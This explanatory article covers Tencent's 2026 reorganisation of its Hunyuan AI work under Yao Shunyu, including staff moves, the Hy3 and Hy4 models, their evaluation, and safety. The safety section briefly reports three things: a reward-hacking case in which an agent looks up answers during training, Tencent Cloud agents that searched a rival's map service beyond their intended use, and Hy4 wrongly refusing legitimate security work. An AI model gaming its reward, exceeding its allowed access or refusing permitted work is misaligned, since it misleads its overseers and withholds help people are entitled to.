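A merger can help when the same model has to read text and interpret images. A multimodal researcher told 36Kr that systems can generally recognise text, images and video with more than 85 percent accuracy, but that understanding what the pictures mean is the hard part. Progress on that depends on the language model's ability to reason. The case for merging is weaker for video and 3D generation, where many of the problems are different. Those teams now also have to compete with language work for computing power within one department.

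### Changes in the multimodal team

Press reports give only partial accounts of the staff turnover that came with the merger. Those involved included Bo Liefeng, who had run the whole multimodal department; Hu Han, who led research on models that interpret images and video (multimodal understanding); and Zhong Zhao, who led work on the algorithms that generate images and video from text.

Hu joined from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing in early 2025. After an earlier reshuffle, Hu moved to a research group in the Large Language Model Department and was already reporting to Yao before the merger. Cheng reported in late July that Hu had resigned and that the group might turn to world models, which predict how a scene or environment will change. Yicai reported in August that Zhong had also left.

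Tian Yonglong, who had worked with Yao at OpenAI, joined in early July. Cheng says Tian joined the language department to succeed Hu as head of vision-language research, while Yicai says Tian joined the multimodal team. Both say Tian reports to Yao. The departments merged a few weeks later, which made the difference mostly irrelevant.

Bo's position is less clear. On 19 August Yicai cited one source close to Tencent, who expected Bo's role to change and thought Tian might become the multimodal head in practice. Three weeks later TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026) relayed a report by the Chinese outlet Guandian that Tian had the post. It placed Tian in the CEO/President's Office, like Yao, and again described Tian as reporting to Yao. The two reports are consistent, but neither cites an announcement by Tencent or mentions a new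 job for Bo.

### AI Data moves to Yao

Z Finance, which gives the fullest account of the latest change, says that Yao also became head of AI Data on 28 September 2026, reporting to Lu, and that Liu Yuhong stepped down. Zhang had written on 15 October that Yao took over the department in September, but credited a compilation of media reports, so the column adds little independent support. China Fund News did not include AI Data in its list of Yao's responsibilities on 11 October. No public announcement by Tencent has come to light, and Z Finance is the only source for the exact date.

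A problem with Hy3 may have been one reason for the move. Cheng, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, writes that a faulty batch of data damaged the model's performance in late May, about a month before its formal release. Yao reportedly told the team, "Data is very important. If this happens again, you are out." Yao was then responsible for the model but, according to Z Finance, not for the department that prepared its data.

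Z Finance explains the change as a way to shorten the cycle in which researchers find a weakness, buy or create data to address it, retrain the model and check the result. When one executive controls the whole cycle, no other department has to agree to each step. But AI Data also evaluates Hunyuan, so the people who test the models now answer to the person responsible for building them. Given what Yao reportedly found in the old training data, Tencent has good reason to withhold some tests from the model teams or to rely on outsiders for them.

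The move also leaves Jiang with only Data Computing Platform among the units that accounts of the reorganisations place under Jiang. This assumes that Chen Peng's reporting line has not changed since December 2025. The change would return Jiang to the data engineering that came before Hunyuan.

Yao still has no authority over the products. Tencent moved the Yuanbao assistant to Tong's cloud group in early 2025, and the reorganisations of 2026 concerned the models and what goes into them. The latest detailed account of the reporting lines is from 29 October, and Yao was still answering questions for the Hunyuan team in late November.

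| Person | Post | Reports to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao Shunyu | Chief AI scientist, CEO/President's Office | Martin Lau | Tencent announcement, December 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu | Head of AI Infra | Lu Shan | Tencent announcement, December 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu | Head of the Foundation Model Department | Lu Shan (inferred) | Tencent announced the post in July 2026 |
| Yao Shunyu | Head of AI Data | Lu Shan | Press reports; unconfirmed |
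| Lu Shan | President of TEG | Tencent's top management | Official biography |
| Jiang Jie | Vice president, probably overseeing Data Computing Platform | Unclear | Inferred from press reports; unconfirmed |
| Chen Peng | Head of Data Computing Platform | Jiang Jie, as of December 2025 | Press report; unconfirmed |
| Tian Yonglong | Head of multimodal models | Yao Shunyu | Press reports; unconfirmed |
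| Bo Liefeng | Unclear since the July merger | Unclear | Single-source report of a likely change |
| Liu Yuhong | Unclear since leaving AI Data | Unclear | Press report; unconfirmed |

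## Models and public positions under Yao in 2026

Yao reportedly concluded that the earlier Hunyuan team had pursued leaderboard rankings and let benchmark questions into its training data. In February 2026 the team began rebuilding its systems for pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to Zimubang's *姚顺雨拒绝想太久* (2026), a column on DoNews. It released five language models between April and November.

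### The rebuild

Yao explained the rebuild on 5 June, in a public conversation with Dowson Tong at a Tencent Cloud conference in Beijing. Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026) includes a transcript that Google's Gemini translated from Chinese, so the exact wording is unreliable. Yao said that building a large model involves no secrets, that a team has to get the infrastructure and data right, and that the algorithms are relatively simple. He added that Hunyuan had completely replaced its infrastructure and made large changes to its data and tests. He said much of the rest, such as whom to hire and when to release a model, depends on taste.

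Yao wanted better and more varied data. Even a model meant only for programming needs training in conversation, search, reasoning and following instructions, because skills learned in one area carry over to others.

The tests changed because a benchmark usually poses one long, precise question, while a real user writes a vague sentence or two and then keeps asking. Yao still saw some value in public benchmarks but thought it was too easy to train a model to fit them. According to the launch text for Hy3 preview, which BestHub's *Hy3 Preview* appears to reproduce, the tests would also include internal test sets, human ratings and exams too recent to be in the training data. One of these exams was the spring 2026 qualifying exam for mathematics doctoral students at Tsinghua, on which Hy3 preview had the highest score of any Chinese model, according to Futu.

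The team also worked closely with the developers of the Yuanbao assistant. Before Hunyuan's own pre-training was ready, Yao sent the strongest post-training engineers to help improve the model behind Yuanbao. Many engineers did not see why. Yao reasoned that Hunyuan would later need Yuanbao's users, and that the product team had to believe the model team was on its side. He said this helped Hy3 preview launch successfully in Yuanbao, and that the chat and search skills developed there carried over to other products.

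### Five models in seven months

| Model | Release in 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | July (preview 23 April) | 295 billion | 21 billion | 256,000 |
| Hy4 preview | 28 August | 770 billion | 49 billion | 1 million |
| Hy4 | 4 November | 770 billion | 49 billion | 1 million |
| Hy4 flash | 16 November | about 220 billion | about 12 billion | 1 million |

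The context length is the amount of text a model can process at once. Tencent has released the weights of all these models, including both previews.

Hy3 preview was the first product of the rebuild. It has 192 experts and uses eight for each token, according to the unofficial site hy3-preview.pages.dev. By May Tencent had connected it to 131 internal products. Yao told Tong that Tencent released a preview to learn about basic flaws that leaderboards miss. On its *Hy4 Preview* information page, Tencent later credited feedback from the preview with making the July version substantially better.

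The team made Hy4 preview 2.6 times as large as Hy3. One researcher said in the November Reddit session that the move had been very hard, National Business Daily reported. The team had run few ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time to see which matter, so it began training with a lot of uncertainty. Training went unexpectedly well, and the researcher compared it to betting everything on one hand and winning.

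The team also hesitated for a long time over how the model should use earlier text. As a model writes, it stores a record of what came before. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several parts of the model share the same record. Multi-head latent attention compresses the record but needs extra calculation to use it. For the same amount of memory, multi-head latent attention gave better answers but was much slower to compute. The team chose it after adopting DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the calculation by using only selected parts of the earlier text.

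Tencent expanded pre-training and post-training for the full Hy4, which can also interpret images and video. In its launch post, Tencent admitted that Hy4 was still far behind the best closed models, especially on its own hardest tests of mathematics, long programming projects and questions about images, according to 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了* (2026).

Hy4 also tends to think for too long, which the team called the hardest behaviour to correct in post-training. To make the smaller Hy4 flash, the team first trained it on Hy4's solutions, which is called distillation, and then used reinforcement learning to keep its reasoning short. Tencent says this halved the number of tokens flash needs to finish a task. According to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯Hy4 flash正式开源* (2026), flash ran at more than 150 tokens a second in Tencent's internal tests.

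### How good the models are

Much of the evidence comes from Tencent. In a blind comparison on 203 engineering tasks, 163 internal experts gave Hy4 preview an average of 2.99 out of 4, against 2.92 for GLM-5.3 and 2.94 for Kimi K3, two other Chinese models (杨, 2026, *腾讯发布混元 Hy4 preview 模型*). Hy4 preview won 46.8 percent of the comparisons with GLM-5.3 and lost 40.4 percent, or about 95 wins and 82 losses, a gap that chance could easily produce. Its lead over Kimi K3, about 104 to 83, is only slightly more convincing.

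Tencent built another test, WorkIndex, from typical jobs in WorkBuddy, an office assistant with more than 10 million daily users. Its tasks include changing a few slides in an existing presentation, repairing a table and processing a video. Hy4 scored 51.4 and flash 42.1, but flash cost about a twentieth as much per task. The team recommends flash for everyday documents and Hy4 for complicated software work with many steps.

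In a separate blind trial, 85 Tencent employees who use WorkBuddy rated the results of 259 tasks. Flash averaged 2.79 out of 4, effectively tied with Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which averaged 2.81. Flash cost 0.26 yuan (about four US cents) per task and took a median of 6.7 minutes. Blind rating limits favouritism, but the tasks and raters all came from one technology company. The trial did not score the larger Hy4, so the result applies only to Flash.

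At the Reddit session, users asked why Hunyuan had not published Hy4's results on familiar tests such as GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. According to Yicai, the team replied that leading models now score too close to the maximum and that it preferred newer tests such as Agents' Last Exam. The reason is fair, but Hy3's information page included both tests, so dropping them makes it harder for outsiders to compare the two generations.

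The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Hy4 second among Chinese models. Agent Arena, which measures how reliably models complete real tasks, placed it 14th in the world and second in China, less than 1 percent behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to 李 (2026), in *Hy4发布，我们让它写了份腾讯研报*. Hy4 cost $0.55 per task, about 62 percent less than Kimi. In 2025, before Yao arrived, Tencent's Turbo S had also ranked second in China on Chatbot Arena, which is based on votes on chat answers. The two rankings are not equivalent, because Agent Arena tests longer work, but they give little sign of a dramatic recovery in Hunyuan's position within China.

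Hy4 trails the best American models more clearly in mathematics. On 4 December Tencent published results on 140 open research problems (凤凰网科技, *腾讯混元Hy4给出悬置65年几何难题否定答案，并开源全部数学推理轨迹*, 2026). Hy4 solved 26.4 percent on a single try at an average cost of $4.81 per problem, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 59.3 percent at $1.55. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $18 per solution for Hy4 and $2.60 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so Hy4 was more expensive for this work despite its low prices.

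The solutions Hy4 presented as complete were wrong less often than those of some rivals, at 9.5 percent compared with 19.1 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Hy4 also settled Hammer's problem, a 65-year-old question about whether X-ray measurements can identify a convex shape, one without dents or holes. It constructed two different convex bodies that give identical readings from two point sources, so measurements from two points are not always enough. It found the construction in one of eight attempts and reported failure in the other seven.

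On 26 November, Tencent told staff that Hy4 would become their default model on 1 January 2027 and that anyone who wanted an outside model would have to apply for a quota. Employees responded with detailed examples of work that the limits would disrupt. Tencent apologised on 4 December and dropped the plan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Just Apologized to Employees and Scrapped Plans* (2026). The examples suggest that many employees still relied on outside models for some of their work, though people may also object to losing a choice even when the default is good.

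### Why Tencent, and whether it was slow

Yao told Tong that the main reason for joining Tencent was its culture. The executives Yao met had been candid about what was going badly, and the company seemed to run on trust more than on metrics. The second reason was Tencent's products, which offer many of the good problems that "The Second Half" had urged researchers to look for. They also supply context, or information about what a person or company is doing. Yao had also made the point about context at the AGI-Next summit in January.

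Tong then raised the common criticism that Tencent had been slow in AI. Yao answered that AI is a long game that has only just begun, and compared the present to the 1970s, when the personal computer was new. He did not expect chatbots to be the only very large applications, and thought the field would become more varied as robotics and models that handle images and sound developed. He also said some detours were normal for a company doing something for the first time.

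This is an argument that a late start need not be fatal, which largely concedes that Tencent started late. Tong gave a more concrete explanation in August, shortly before the release of Hy4 preview. He admitted to some anxiety and said that Hunyuan had been rebuilt several times and that a serious shortage of computing power had slowed both training and products, according to 爱范儿's *实测混元Hy4 Preview* (2026). This fits the reports that Yao had repeatedly pressed executives for more computing power.

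By then Tencent's capital spending had risen well above its 2025 rate, and AI was also reducing profits. DoNews' *腾讯Hy4* reported that third-quarter revenue rose 8 percent from a year earlier to 207.3 billion yuan, but operating profit fell 6 percent. Without new AI products, it would have risen 8 percent. This suggests those products cost Tencent about 14 percent of the previous year's operating profit, and more if they were already losing money then.

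Tencent's spending grew sharply in the months before Hy4's release, at the same time as the change in leadership. Hy4 is better than Hy3 but also much larger, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from Yao's decisions and how much from having more machines.

### Model size and open weights

The team answered developers' questions publicly for the first time on 21 November, in a two-hour session on Reddit. Most published accounts attribute the answers to the team rather than to Yao personally.

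One user asked why Hunyuan had stopped at roughly 700 billion parameters when ByteDance and Kimi seemed to be heading for three to five trillion. The team said smaller models can beat larger ones and cost less, citing Hy3 and Hy4. But it plans to make the next generation much larger, and to do more reinforcement learning on Hy4. Asked about restrictions on advanced chips, the team said it was getting as much as it could out of the hardware it had. Its preference for smaller models may therefore be partly due to the shortage of computing power.

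Another user wanted fewer active parameters, so that models would run faster at home. A researcher replied that this might not help in a data centre, where a machine serves many people at once and their combined requests use most of the experts. If the processors have spare computing power, the team would rather use more parameters per token and get better answers. The user pointed out that a home computer serves one person and spends much of its time reading parameters from memory. A computer that reads 250 gigabytes a second could produce at most about 20 tokens a second with 12 billion active parameters of one byte each, but about 80 with 3 billion. The researcher accepted the distinction and said that Hunyuan would design its models for personal devices differently.

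Users also asked whether Tencent would still release the weights if it had the most powerful AI in the world. The team said only that it is continuing with open models for now.

### Safety

At a science symposium, Yao warned that AI would become good enough at hacking and biology to do real harm, according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026). Yao expected AI to speed up drug development but also to create a risk of bioweapons and new pandemics, and thought biology might be harder to manage than hacking. Yao urged all Chinese and open-source AI companies to take these dangers seriously, but defended open models, arguing that they can also strengthen defences. These warnings concern people misusing AI, not AI systems escaping human control.

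Tencent tried to limit one of these risks through Hy4's training data. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reported that the company restricted cybersecurity material to "defensive" content. According to the Ukrainian site Internetua, Tencent left out instructions for building hacking tools and breaking into systems, and trained the model to find software flaws and help fix them. Leaving material out of an open model's training data has an advantage over teaching the model to refuse, because people who download the weights can often remove refusals with a little extra training but would have to supply missing knowledge themselves.

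Tencent released Hy4's weights on 20 November along with a System Card, which covers the model's safety tests, their results and known risks, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026). Tencent had described some of the findings at the launch. Its security specialists found no sign that Hy4 raised the risk of hacking, and judged that it could not make harmful biological experiments much easier. Tencent rated Hy4's biological abilities far below the high-risk level because the model could not turn basic knowledge into usable laboratory procedures.

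The team was more specific on Reddit, saying that Hy4 is very good at finding software vulnerabilities but relatively weak at exploiting them. This is roughly what the choice of training data should produce. Finding a flaw is still the first step in an attack, and a skilled attacker could do the rest, so the result does not justify the claim in some reports that Tencent removed the model's hacking abilities. Tencent ran the tests itself, though outsiders can now use the open weights to check the results.

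Restrictions can also hinder defenders. One user asked whether Hy4 would refuse to help security engineers investigating a break-in or analysing malicious software. The team acknowledged that it still needs to reduce wrongful refusals of this kind.

It also described a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended work. An agent with internet access during training may look up the answer instead of solving the problem. Researchers have to block that shortcut before they can tell whether training has taught the model anything.

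Tencent had trouble in October with agents linked to Tencent Cloud, which it was using to test other companies' models. It disclosed that the agents had behaved unexpectedly and searched for information on Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba. Tencent said that its Hunyuan models were not involved and that an internal review found no evidence of deliberate targeting. It promised tighter control of agents' internet access.

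The team is also using Hy4 to help develop AI, through a system of research agents called Hyra. Tencent described similar work with Hy4 preview as an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. With Hyra 2.0, Hy4 made the training system for a small model 20.1 percent faster. It also trained a small model that did better on several tests. The team said on Reddit that most of the gain came from processing more data in the same time, and that Hy4 was still not good enough at judging which training ideas were worth trying. Researchers therefore still have to make those choices. The team is now developing Hyra 3.0.
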